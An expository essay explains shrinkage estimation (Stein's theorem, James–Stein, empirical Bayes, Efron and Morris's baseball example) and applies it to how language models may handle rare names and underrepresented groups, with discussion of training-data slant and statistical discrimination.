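# Shrinkage estimation as a framework for how language models treat underrepresented groups

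## Models, names and groups with little data

Shrinkage estimation is a family of statistical methods for estimating many similar quantities at once when some have plenty of data and others have very little. The methods move each noisy estimate toward a common value, and move it further when it is based on less data. Government statisticians use them to publish poverty rates for counties where a national survey reached only a few dozen households.

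A language model is in a comparable position whenever a user types in somebody's name. When a recruiter pastes in a CV, the output depends partly on what the training text contained about people with that name, or about the group the name suggests. The amount of such text varies widely between names. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, counted how often 3,757 American first names appear in C4, a large collection of cleaned web pages. The median was 163,014 times for names typical of white men and 13,149 for names typical of Hispanic women. In BookCorpus, a much smaller collection, these medians were 3,074 and 219. Names typical of minority groups are not always rarer, though. Those typical of Black men had a median of 125,743 in C4, about three times the figure for white women's names.

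An estimate based only on a few mentions of a person will be erratic, while one that ignores those mentions treats the person as a generic member of some group. Shrinkage, the standard compromise, pulls the estimate based on those mentions toward the group average. Statisticians have worked out when this improves estimates and when it misleads, so shrinkage is a useful standard of comparison even for models that nobody designed to estimate anything about names.

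### Pretraining, post-training and tokens

Developers build a language model in two phases. In the first, pretraining, an algorithm runs through a large body of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) reports that OLMo 7B, an open model whose training text is public, was trained on 2.46 trillion such pieces. This phase produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives.

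Post-training then shapes how the model behaves toward users. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed OLMo 3, a later model in the same family, through its three post-training stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate about 2.1 million example responses to instructions. Direct preference optimization then trains it on pairs of answers, one better than the other. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards correct answers on tasks that a program can check.

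Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A common name such as Emily may be a single token, while Emilee is split into two, "Emi" and "lee". In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) ran 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register through 12 tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Only 23,095 names were a single token in at least one tokenizer. Among the more frequent names with a clear demographic profile, 64.8% of those typical of white men were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 12.1% of those typical of Black women. Frequency and length explain part of that gap. After adjustment for both, the odds of being a single token were still 0.42 times as high for names typical of Black people as for names typical of white people.

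Two million post-training examples can't include much direct evidence about most of half a million names. Any effect of post-training on how a model treats a rare name must therefore come largely from examples about other names, or from what the model learns about people in general.

### Names as group signals

Researchers have long used names to signal group membership while holding everything else fixed. Nayeem and Rafiei recount the classic field experiment, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) found that applicants with white-sounding names got roughly 50% more callbacks than comparable applicants with Black-sounding names. Audits of language models borrow this design, using group-associated names, meaning names held mostly by people of one ethnic group or gender. Human raters in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) could largely tell race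 and gender from such names, so the names contain information that a model could use.

Names are a rough signal of race. Wolfe and Caliskan labeled each name with the race its bearers most often reported, so many bearers fall outside the labeled group. Names also suggest class, region and immigration cohort, and *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé screening, cautions that models respond to all of these signals together. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) uses three established lists of Black and white first names, and no name appears in all three lists for any group. An effect found with one list may therefore be specific to that list.

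The format of a question can affect a model's answers as much as the names in it. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, who gave models hiring, lending and medical-triage applications that differed only by name. None of their 36 planned contrasts remained significant after statistical correction, and switching between rating and ranking the applicants changed the results about as much as the demographic differences did.

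### Sampling noise and systematic slant

Suppose 60% of people with some rare name hold a university degree, and the training text contains ten passages, each about a different, randomly chosen person with that name. The share of graduates among those ten people is one estimate of the rate. Statisticians call this a direct estimate because it uses only data about people with that name.

Over many imaginary repetitions, with ten fresh passages each time, the share would average 60%. The estimator therefore has no bias, in the statistical sense of a gap between its average and the truth. Any single set of ten could easily give 40% or 80%, however. Variance measures that scatter, as the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, and here it is 0.6 × 0.4 / 10 = 0.024. The mean squared error is the average squared distance from the truth, and it combines the two:

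mean squared error = bias² + variance

A cruder estimator ignores the ten passages and always gives 70%, the average over all names. Its variance is zero and its bias is 0.10, so its mean squared error is 0.01, less than half that of the direct estimate. Averaging the two estimates does slightly better still, with a bias of 0.05, a variance of 0.006 and a mean squared error of 0.0085. With 1,000 passages, the direct estimate's error drops to 0.00024, far below that of the other two. Shrinkage sets the weights on the direct estimate and the overall average according to how much data there is.

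All of this assumed that the passages were a representative sample. Suppose instead that most text about the name comes from crime reports, and that only 45% of the bearers who appear there have degrees. The direct estimate now has a bias of 15 points. Its mean squared error is 0.047 with ten passages, 0.0227 with a thousand and 0.0225 with a million. That last figure is the squared bias, and more text of the same kind will not bring the error below it, because additional passages reduce sampling noise (the scatter that comes from having few passages) but not the systematic slant of the source.

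Survey researchers have measured a case of this. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three surveys of American adults with official vaccination counts. A survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week and overstated uptake by 17 percentage points in May 2021. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 was off by 4.2 points. They split the error of a survey average into three factors:

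error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here N is the population size, n the number of respondents, σ the spread of the outcome in the population, and ρ the correlation between answering the survey and being vaccinated. With about 255 million adults, 250,000 answers and a vaccination rate near one half, a correlation of about 0.01 is enough to produce a 17-point error. In April the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a simple random sample of fewer than ten people.

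Web text looks more like the Facebook survey than like the panel. In a large sample of OLMo's training text, Thaler and colleagues found that female terms outnumbered male ones for only 28 of 220 occupations, and that women's share was lower than in US labour statistics. Some slants come from writing habits. In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) point to the "white default". Readers assume a person is white unless the text mentions another race, so writers seldom use the word "white". Another trillion tokens of similar text would give a more precise estimate of what such text contains, but would not remove the slant this habit causes.

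Noise and slant are hard to separate for rare names. If ten passages about a name all concern one court case, they carry about as much information as a single passage, and the estimate is noisier than it would be with ten independent passages. Shrinkage reduces only noise, so if the common value comes from the same slanted text, moving a rare name's estimate toward it makes the estimate steadier but not fair.

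### Which rate is the right one

In the degree example, "the truth" was a fact about the world. For a language model, it is often unclear what quantity, which statisticians call the estimand, an output should match. There are at least three candidates: the rate in the training text, the rate in the world, and a norm that somebody has chosen. This division follows *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018), which distinguishes the world according to data, the world as it is, and the world as it should and could be. The paper uses "statistical bias" for the gap between the data and the world, which comes from unrepresentative sampling and measurement error. Societal bias is the gap between the world as it is and the ideal, and it would remain even if the data were perfect.

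A medical example shows how far the text, the population and the needs of a task can diverge. Hansen and colleagues searched a public collection of 1.2 trillion tokens for mentions of 18 diseases and counted the racial terms nearby. Terms for Black people made up 45.70% of the race-linked mentions, while Black people are 12.05% of the US population. A model that invented patients with these diseases and made 46% of them Black would match the text almost exactly, but that share would be nearly four times the share in the population. A fairer comparison is with who actually has each disease, and there too the text over-represented Black patients for every disease except hepatitis B. Whether 46% suits a set of teaching cases depends on their purpose. Hansen and colleagues deny that there is a clear ideal distribution, and note that strictly matching the population could erase small groups. Pacific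 Islanders, at 0.19% of the population, would make up about two patients in a thousand.

The same kind of correction can also look good or bad depending on where the model started. Thaler and colleagues found that the older OLMo base model wrote about women in most occupations even less often than its training text did. Post-training reduced that shortfall, which brought outputs closer to the workforce's gender balance. Gadhia and colleagues had OLMo 3 write stories about workers of unstated gender. In nearly all of 84 occupations, its base model already made the worker a woman more often than labour statistics would suggest. Post-training moved outputs further from the workforce's gender balance by making female characters even more common, and by the last stage the odds of a female character were 3.14 times those of the base model.

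That is a failure only if the models are meant to estimate the makeup of the workforce, and Gadhia and colleagues say the workforce is a reference point, not a target. Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues make the same reservation in *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), which covers 1.5 million worker profiles from four models. White workers' share of those profiles was 31 percentage points below their share in labour statistics, and Hispanic workers' share was 17 points above.

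In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that more than half do not specify whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. They attribute Google Gemini's images of racially diverse Nazis to a failure to distinguish fair differentiation between groups from harmful prejudice. The images were historically inaccurate, even if they met a norm of diversity.

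In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) wrote 697 scenarios with two equally qualified candidates and asked models who was likely to succeed and who should. In one hiring scenario, Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, predicted that the white candidate would get the interview, citing documented discrimination, but chose the other candidate when asked who should get it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the candidates equally in both answers. Equal treatment is defensible as a decision, but it is wrong as a forecast of a labour market that discriminates. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that equal treatment is disputed even as a norm, since some theories of justice favour the disadvantaged candidate when qualifications are equal.

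### Two questions and an analogy

Pretraining may overfit rare names and groups, so that a language model learns associations from chance details in a few passages. It may instead do something closer to pooling, in which the model handles a rare name by drawing on what it learned about similar names that appear in more text.

The other concerns post-training. A correction that works like pooling should weaken as evidence accumulates about the name, the group or the person, whereas the strength of an override does not depend on that evidence. For an applicant with a rare name and twenty years of documented work, the name's associations should hardly matter under pooling, and neither should any adjustment for them. An override would make the same adjustment for this applicant as for one who had submitted no information.

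Both questions rest on an analogy between a language model and a statistician doing shrinkage. The statistician has a table with a count, an estimate and a weight for each name, but no language model stores such a table. As Wolfe and Caliskan point out, neural models do not form their representations directly from counts of which words occur together, so their test for overfitting had to be indirect. They treated a name as overfit if the model's processing moved its vector, the list of numbers that represents it, far from its starting point and yet produced much the same vector in every sentence. This test does not show how wrong the model is about anyone. Testing the analogy requires experiments that vary the amount of evidence and measure how far the output moves.

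## How shrinkage estimation works

Shrinkage theory grew out of a 1950s theorem about estimating several averages at once. In practice, shrinkage uses a formula to weight a unit's own data against the average of similar units.

### Stein's theorem

Suppose a researcher measures k quantities once each. Each measurement equals the true value plus noise, which follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a known variance of 1 and is independent across measurements. The obvious estimate of each true value is the measurement itself.

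Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, compared the usual method with other rules by total squared error, the squared distance between estimate and truth summed over all k quantities. With one or two quantities, no other rule has an expected total error that is at least as low for all true values and lower for some. With three or more, Stein proved that some rules have a smaller expected total error whatever the true values are. He thanked John Tukey and Herbert Robbins for helping to break down his conviction that the usual method must be sound.

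In 1961, James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave an explicit formula:

estimate of quantity i = (1 − (k − 2) / S) × xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the measurement and S is the sum of all k squared measurements. The formula moves every measurement toward zero by the same proportion. The raw measurements have an expected total error of k. The James–Stein estimator's expected error is 2 when all the true values are zero, and it rises toward k but never reaches it as the true values move away from zero. If S is smaller than k − 2, the formula moves the measurements past zero, and an improved version stops at zero.

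Zero is a convenient shrinkage target, but any value fixed in advance works. Statisticians often use the average of the measurements instead. Estimating that average uses a little of the information in the data, so k − 3 replaces k − 2 and the guarantee holds only for four or more quantities.

Stein thought of shrinkage geometrically, with the k true values as the coordinates of one point and the k measurements as the coordinates of another. Noise is as likely to push a measurement up as down, but its square is never negative, so the measured point's squared distance from zero exceeds the true point's by k on average. The measured point therefore tends to lie too far out, and pulling it toward zero usually brings it closer to the true point.

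A triangle shows how far to pull the measured point toward zero. When k is large, nearly all the noise is perpendicular to the line from zero to the true point, because that line is only one of k directions. Zero, the true point and the measured point therefore form nearly a right-angled triangle, whose longest side runs from zero to the measured point. The point on that side closest to the true point lies a fraction 1 − k/S of the way from zero, almost exactly where the James–Stein estimate lies. Brown and Zhao, in *A Geometrical Explanation of Stein Shrinkage*, start from Stein's heuristic and use the symmetry of the problem to draw it in two dimensions.

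Efron's textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives a short proof, which ends in an exact expression for the estimator's expected total error:

k − (k − 2)² × (the average of 1/S over repeated measurements)

The second term is positive whenever k exceeds 2, so the estimator always lowers the expected total error. The reduction is smaller when the true values are farther from the target. If ten true values each lie ten noise standard deviations from the target, the expected total error falls only from 10 to about 9.94.

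### Eighteen baseball players

Statisticians were slow to use the theorem. Tukey told a 1972 meeting that it would reduce error by no more than ten percent in practice. Efron and Morris (1975) replied with examples in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*. The best known example uses batting averages (a player's hits divided by his official turns at bat).

Efron and Morris took 18 major league players who each had 45 at-bats early in the 1970 season and predicted each player's average for the rest of it. Because the players had the same number of at-bats, their early averages were roughly equally noisy, as the formula requires. Efron and Morris included Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter, because they expected an extreme player to be a hard case for shrinkage.

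After a transformation that gives each average a noise variance of about 1, the formula put a weight of 0.209 on the player's own record and 0.791 on the mean of all 18 players. Clemente's early average of .400 became a prediction of .290, and he hit .346 from then on. Thurman Munson's .178 became .244, and he went on to hit .316. Shrinkage cut the total squared error on the transformed scale by a factor of 3.5, from 17.56 to 5.01. *Contributions of Carl Morris in sports analytics, a memorium* (Albert, 2024) gives the totals in ordinary batting-average units as 0.077 and 0.022, citing a later article by the same pair. Shrinkage gave a better prediction for 15 players and a worse one for three, including Clemente.

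The shrinkage was this strong because the early averages differed mostly by luck. Their standard deviation was about 0.070, and chance alone would produce about 0.066 for hitters of identical ability. Major league hitters are similar in ability, so shrinkage helped them more than it would help a group with larger real differences. The "true" values were also noisy, since one player had only 70 at-bats in the rest of the season. Efron and Morris point out that this noise adds to the error of both methods and so makes shrinkage look less effective than it was.

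Many people found the result paradoxical because a good month for Clemente raises the prediction for Munson, even though the two bat independently. It does so by raising the estimate of how well major league hitters generally bat. That information helps because 45 at-bats give only a rough measure of Munson's own ability.

### A weight for each unit

Sample sizes differ between names, so one weight does not suit all of them. We can derive the right weight for each name by splitting the error into variance and squared bias.

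Let y be the direct estimate for one unit, which averages n observations. If single observations of that unit have variance σ², the within-unit variance, then y has a sampling variance of σ²/n. Let the true values of different units scatter around a mean m with variance τ², the between-unit variance. A compromise estimate puts weight w on the unit's own data and the rest on the mean:

estimate = w × y + (1 − w) × m

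Its error has two sources. The noise in y enters multiplied by w, and the unit's real distance from m enters multiplied by 1 − w. Averaged over many units, the expected squared error is

w² × σ²/n + (1 − w)² × τ²

A larger w increases the first term, which is variance, and decreases the second, which is squared bias. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best compromise:

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n) = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

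This is the pooling weight. The ratio σ²/τ² is the sample size at which a unit's own data and the general mean get equal weight. The derivation does not require normal distributions, but if both the noise and the true values are normal, no other use of the unit's data has a smaller average squared error.

No pooling sets w to 1 and leaves every direct estimate unchanged, which is right only if units differ so widely that the mean is useless. Complete pooling sets w to 0, so every unit gets the same value, which is right only if units do not differ at all. Partial pooling uses any w between 0 and 1.

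Suppose, for example, that a text collection mentions names in favourable and unfavourable contexts, and the unfavourable rate averages 10% across names. Suppose also that the true rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across names, so τ² = 0.03² = 0.0009. Each mention is either unfavourable or not, so the within-name variance is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. The ratio of within-name to between-name variance is 0.09 / 0.0009 = 100, so the weight is n/(n + 100).

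One name appears 4 times, twice unfavourably. Its direct estimate is 50% and its weight is 4/104, or about 0.038, so its partial-pooling estimate is 10% + 0.038 × 40 points, or about 11.5%. Another name appears 900 times with an unfavourable rate of 20%. Its weight is 0.9, so its estimate moves only from 20% to 19%.

The formula for expected squared error also shows how much error each approach produces. The last three columns give the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) in percentage points.

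| Mentions | Weight on own data | No pooling | Complete pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 | 15.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 900 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.9 |

For the name with four mentions, nearly all the benefit of shrinkage comes from ignoring the 50%, which prevents a large error. The estimate of 11.5% still has a typical error of 2.9 points, barely below the 3 points for a name that never appears, so it provides little information about this particular name.

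The weights depend heavily on how much names really differ. If the real standard deviation across names were 1 point, the ratio would be 900, and the common name's estimate would shrink from 20% to 15%. If it were 10 points, the ratio would be 9, and the rare name's estimate would be about 22%. We therefore need some idea of the real variation to say whether a model shrinks too much or too little.

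Shrinkage can also change rankings when sample sizes differ, but not when every estimate gets the same weight. Efron and Morris estimated rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest measured rate was 29% above what its residents' ages would predict, with a standard error of 30 points. The next was 21% above, with a standard error of 4 points. Shrinking these figures toward the average excess of zero reduced the first to 3.5% and the second to 19%, so the second city ranked far above the first.

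Crime statistics show the same pattern. In *Shrinkage estimation of rate statistics*, Holsbø and Perduca (2018) estimated violent crime rates for Norwegian towns. They gave each town's own rate a weight of n/(n + 922), where n is the town's population, and gave the rest of the weight to the average, which therefore counts as much as 922 inhabitants. Shrinkage lowered the estimate for Havsik, which has 1,054 people and had the country's highest rate in 2016, from 1.8% to 1.2%. It changed the estimate for Oslo, which has 658,390 people, by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

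### Empirical Bayes

The name example assumed that the mean and the real variation were known. In practice, statisticians have to estimate both from the data. A Bayesian statistician uses a prior distribution to describe what is plausible before seeing a unit's data, then updates it with that data. In empirical Bayes, the statistician estimates the prior from the whole set of units instead of supplying it from personal judgment.

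*Empirical Bayes Methods in Labor Economics* (Walters, 2024) describes shrinkage estimation in three steps. The first is to compute a direct estimate and a standard error for each unit. The second is to estimate the distribution of true values, which in the simplest version means estimating their average and variance. The third is to combine each direct estimate with that distribution, using the pooling weight.

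The second step needs care because direct estimates vary more than the true values do. If every name had the same unfavourable rate, names with four mentions would still show rates from 0% to 50% or more by chance. The recipe therefore subtracts the average squared standard error from the variance of the direct estimates, which leaves an estimate of the real variation. Holsbø and Perduca skip the subtraction and fit their prior to the raw crime rates, so their estimate of the real variation between towns is probably too high and their figure of 922 extra inhabitants too low.

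The James–Stein estimator is a special case of this recipe. When the noise variance is 1 for every unit, the ideal weight on the target is 1/(1 + τ²), and (k − 2)/S is an unbiased estimate of that weight. Efron calculates that with ten units, and real variation as large as the noise, having to estimate the prior makes the James–Stein estimator's expected error only 20% higher than that of a statistician who knows the true prior.

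However, shrunken estimates understate how much units differ. Walters shows that their variance is smaller than that of the true values, while the variance of the direct estimates is larger. If every name in the example had 100 mentions, the shrunken rates would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, compared with 3 for the true rates.

### Exchangeability

Stein's guarantee holds for every possible set of true values, but rules that keep it can behave absurdly when sample sizes are unequal. Morris and Lysy (2012) explain in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* that when variances differ a lot, such rules have to shrink the noisiest estimates less than the precise ones. In their example of heart-bypass surgery results at 31 New York hospitals, a rule with this reversed pattern moved the estimate for a hospital with only 67 patients about 8% of the way toward the state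 average, while a hierarchical model moved it 93% of the way.

Statisticians therefore mostly give up the stronger guarantee and model the true values as draws from one common distribution. The Fay–Herriot model, a standard tool of survey statisticians, has this structure too. The usual justification is exchangeability, the assumption that nothing known distinguishes the units before their data are seen. Holsbø and Perduca compare this assumption with two alternatives, using the example of crime rates in different towns. One estimate would serve for all the towns if their rates were identical, while each town would need its own prior if the rates were unrelated. Treating the towns as similar but not identical leads to a shared prior and partial pooling.

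Exchangeability depends on what the statistician knows. If some regions of Norway are more prone to crime, the assumption fails for the country as a whole, and Holsbø and Perduca suggest separate priors for each region. Names are a harder case because the amount of data may itself be informative. The usual weights assume that a unit's true value is unrelated to its standard error, and Walters warns that shrinkage may perform poorly when the two are correlated. If rare names belong disproportionately to recent immigrants, and writers describe immigrants differently, then the average over all names is a poor target for rare names, which are shrunk furthest toward it, and the choice of target matters more than the weight.

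Stein's theorem does not require the quantities being estimated to be similar. Robbins imagined estimating a butterfly in Ecuador, an oyster in Maryland and the temperature of a star together, and the theorem would cover that case if the measurements met its conditions. But there is little reason to combine unrelated quantities. They will rarely lie near a common target, so the gain will usually be tiny. It is also hard to imagine a decision that depends on their total error, as Walters argues of a similar set of economic quantities. By contrast, a government that funds hundreds of schools, or a company whose software reads millions of names, has reason to care about total error.

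### Limits of the guarantee

Shrinkage can reduce the total error while increasing the error for some units. Stein pointed out that this is unavoidable, because no method beats the usual estimate of a single quantity in all circumstances. A method that reduces the total error must therefore do worse on certain components in some circumstances. Units far from the target tend to be the ones with larger errors, as Clemente was.

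The total also counts every unit's error equally, which is an ethical or practical choice. Morris and Lysy ask whether hospital administrators would trade errors at a children's hospital against errors elsewhere. They note that if some errors matter much more than others, the James–Stein estimator may no longer beat the raw averages on the weighted total.

The theory also assumes that the variance of the noise is known or can be estimated. The original theorem takes it as known, and James and Stein extended the result to an unknown variance that can be estimated from separate data. Stein remarked that without such data the usual estimator becomes admissible again, meaning that no other rule does at least as well in every case and better in some. Someone who sees only that one name has a rate of 50% and another 20%, with no counts or repeated observations, cannot tell luck from a real difference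 and so has no basis for choosing a weight.

Shrinkage does not remove a slant shared by all the data. The two weights add up to 1, so if the direct estimate and the target both shift by the same amount, the final estimate shifts by that amount too. Suppose that the way a text collection was assembled adds 5 points to every name's unfavourable rate. The common name in the example would then show 25% instead of 20%, and the average over names would be 15% instead of 10%. With a weight of 0.9 on the direct estimate, the final estimate is 24%, which is 5 points above the earlier 19%.

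Shrinkage also fails to remove a slant that affects only some names, but for a different reason. If reporters cover crimes more often when the suspect has a certain kind of name, rates will differ between names for reasons unrelated to the people who have them. The second step of the empirical Bayes recipe counts those differences as real variation. This raises the pooling weights, so frequently mentioned names keep most of their slant.

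### Correlated mentions

The formula's n counts independent observations, but mentions of a name are often related: a hundred articles may follow one celebrity's divorce, or a hundred websites may copy one article. If r is the average correlation between two mentions of a name, the effective sample size is

effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The effective sample size is the number of independent mentions that would give an equally precise average. With a correlation of only r = 0.01, the 900 mentions of the common name count as about 90 independent ones. This lowers the name's pooling weight from 0.9 to 0.47 and its estimate from 19% to 14.7%. More mentions of the same kind would not help much, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/r, which is 100 here.

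Copied text can distort the estimate far more. Suppose a name has 400 independent mentions, 40 of them unfavourable, and 500 websites also carry the same unfavourable article about someone with that name. The raw rate is 540 out of 900, or 60%, and a statistician who takes n to be 900 will shrink it only to 55%. The effective sample size of that raw average is about 3.2, and using this instead of 900 would bring the estimate down to 11.6%. Counting the article once is better still. That leaves 41 unfavourable mentions out of 401, or about 10.2%, and this rate gets a weight of 0.8 in the shrunken estimate.

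Ignoring the correlation leads to too little shrinkage, for two reasons. It makes the standard errors too small, which directly raises the weight on each name's own data. Empirical Bayes then subtracts too little noise when estimating the real variation between names, which raises the weights further. The crime example has a similar weakness, since Holsbø and Perduca assume that each inhabitant is reported for at most one crime a year. In a town of a thousand people, one person with a dozen reports could make a high rate look much better supported than it is.

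Whether a celebrity's 500 articles should count as 500 observations depends on which rate is being estimated. They count as only one observation of the rate among people with that name, because they all describe the same person. If the target is the rate in the training text, the 60% is exact and has no sampling noise, so it needs no shrinkage.

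## What to shrink toward, and who bears the error

The name example shrank every rate toward 10%, the average over all names. Suppose the rare name and the frequent name both belong to a group whose names average 14%, and a statistician shrinks toward that figure instead. With the same pooling weights, the estimate for the rare name (4 mentions, half of them unfavourable) rises from 11.5% to 15.4%. The estimate for the frequent name (900 mentions, 20% unfavourable) rises only from 19.0% to 19.4%.

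The target has a weight of 96% in the rare name's estimate and 10% in the frequent name's, so the rare name's estimate picks up nearly all of any bias in the target.

Group means are attractive targets because they usually give better predictions than the overall mean. Suppose a fifth of all names belong to the group averaging 14% and the rest average 9%, so the overall mean is 10%. The real variance between names was 9 squared percentage points, and group membership accounts for 4 of them. For a name with four mentions, switching to the group mean and adjusting the weights to match cuts the typical error from 2.9 points to 2.2. For a name with 900 mentions, the gain is less than a tenth of a point.

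The more accurate target lowers the weight on each name's own record, because names differ less from their own group's mean than from the overall mean. The rare name's weight drops from 0.038 to 0.022, and its estimate becomes 14.8%.

A statistician can also use several characteristics at once by shrinking each unit toward its prediction from a regression, as Morris and Lysy describe. Each coefficient uses one degree of freedom, which is negligible with thousands of names. When the units are people, though, predictive accuracy is not the only consideration in choosing the characteristics.

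### Statistical discrimination

Economists use the term statistical discrimination for judging a person partly by the average of a group. Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, described an employer who sees a job applicant's test score and knows the applicant's group. The score equals the applicant's true productivity plus random error. The employer's best prediction is then

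predicted productivity = w × test score + (1 − w) × group mean

Here w is the variance of productivity within the group, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the test error. This is the pooling weight again, with a test score as the direct estimate. If w is 0.6 and two applicants both score 70, the prediction is 66 for the one from a group averaging 60 and 62 for the one from a group averaging 50, so an employer can treat them differently without disliking either group.

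Groups can have identical averages and still fare differently. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, considered a test that is less reliable for one group than for another. Suppose both groups average 60, but w, the weight on an applicant's own score, is 0.6 for the first group and 0.3 for the second. An applicant who scores 80 gets a prediction of 72 in the first group and 66 in the second, while one who scores 40 gets 48 in the first and 54 in the second. The less reliable test hurts strong candidates in the second group and helps weak ones.

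Aigner and Cain pointed out that these gains and losses cancel within each group, so average predicted productivity still equals average true productivity. To explain why a whole group might earn less than its productivity warrants, they assumed that employers dislike risk and pay less when they are less sure of a worker's productivity.

Scarce data have the same effect as a noisy test. If an employer knows little about the schools or firms on an applicant's CV, an excellent record there will count for less than the same record at familiar ones, even if the employer is right about every group's average.

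### Objections to group means, and replies

Courts have ruled against some uses of group averages while accepting that the averages were correct. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that had required women to pay 14.84% more than men into a pension fund because women live longer on average. The majority reasoned that the Civil Rights Act protects individuals, and that many women do not outlive the average man. In 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down an exemption that had allowed insurers to charge men and women different premiums.

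Statisticians have often regarded such pricing as ordinary good practice. *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US Medicare agency, cites car insurance as a long-running success for shrinkage. Insurers group drivers by characteristics such as age, gender and marital status, and shrink each group's noisy accident rate.

One moral objection is that a group's average may result from injustice. If schools failed a group's children, the group's test scores will be lower, and an employer who shrinks toward that lower mean adds a second disadvantage. Ash and colleagues mention a related precaution in employment discrimination cases, where expert witnesses typically have to leave job rank out of their regressions because the employer controls rank and may have assigned it unfairly.

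Another objection is that the prediction can cause the outcome it predicts. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, modelled employers who believe that fewer members of one group are qualified and therefore hold them to a higher standard. Training then pays off less for that group, so fewer of its members train and the employers' belief proves correct, even though the groups started with equal ability.

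Defenders of group means reply that nobody can avoid generalising. Schauer (2003) argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* that even decisions that look individual rest on generalisations, such as the belief that people with good test scores usually do good work. The overall mean is also a group mean, for a very broad group. Shrinking toward it in the name example would, on average, make rare names from the 14% group look almost 4 points better than they are and the other rare names about 1 point worse. Ignoring the group therefore moves error onto other names and increases the total error.

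This reply is right about the arithmetic, but the errors from group means fall on particular people. If a rare name from the 14% group has a true rate of 9%, shrinking toward the group mean gives an estimate of about 13.9% on average, while shrinking toward the overall mean gives about 10%. Every employer who uses the same group mean will make the same mistake about the same person. Test noise differs from one test to the next, so an applicant who was unlucky once can try elsewhere. The fact that group-based errors repeat is probably the best reason to treat them as worse than random errors of the same size.

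More evidence about the individual, such as a longer test or a work sample, would ease the disagreement, because it raises w and makes the choice of target matter less. But gathering that evidence costs money, and an employer who can predict fairly well from group means has less reason to pay for it.

### Units far from the target

Even with a good target, shrinkage does badly by units that differ a lot from it. Walters gives the expected squared error for a single unit, and it follows from his expression that shrinking helps that unit only if

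(distance of the true value from the target)² < 2τ² + σ²/n

where τ² is the real variance between units and σ²/n is the noise in the unit's own estimate. In the original name example, with a target of 10%, the limit is about 4.4 points for a name with 900 mentions and 15.6 points for a name with four. So a frequent name with a true rate of 20% loses from shrinkage, though not much, since its typical error rises from 1.0 point to about 1.3.

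Shrinkage reduces the typical error for a rare name with the same true rate from 15 points to 9.6. But while the direct estimate could have been far too high or far too low, the shrunken estimate is about 9.6 points too low on average and hardly varies between samples.

Roberto Clemente's average for the rest of the 1970 season was 1.18 noise standard deviations above the players' early mean, close to the limit of about 1.24. So his raw early average and his shrunken prediction were wrong by almost the same amount, in opposite directions.

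Efron and Morris proposed protecting such players with limited translation, which shrinks as usual but never moves an estimate more than a fixed number of standard errors from the unit's own data. Full shrinkage had moved Clemente's estimate 1.56 standard errors. With a limit of 0.68, his prediction becomes .351, close to the .346 he went on to hit.

In theory, this limit keeps 80% of the expected reduction in total error. Under full shrinkage, a player's expected squared error could be as much as 4.60 times that of his raw average, and the limit reduces this to 1.52 times. For the 18 players, the limit raised total squared error from 5.01 under full shrinkage to 5.83, still only a third of the figure for the raw averages. A looser limit instead lowered the total to about 4.5 and gave Clemente an estimate of .334.

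The limit made predictions worse for players who had merely been lucky or unlucky. Frank Robinson started at .378 and hit .298 afterwards. Full shrinkage predicted .286, and the 0.68 limit raised that to .329. Thurman Munson, whose slow start was mostly bad luck, had the largest error under every method, and the limit increased it by lowering his prediction from .244 to .218. Early averages alone aren't enough to distinguish a great hitter from a lucky one. Efron and Morris knew from earlier seasons that Clemente was a great hitter, and a target that used those seasons would have been a more direct remedy.

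A limit of this kind would be a poor idea for rare names. The standard error for a name with four mentions is 15 points, so a limit of 0.68 standard errors would let the 50% estimate fall only to about 40%. But if 1,000 names with four mentions each had a true rate of 10%, about 52 of them would show a rate of 50% or more by chance. The limit would leave those names with estimates about four times the true rate.

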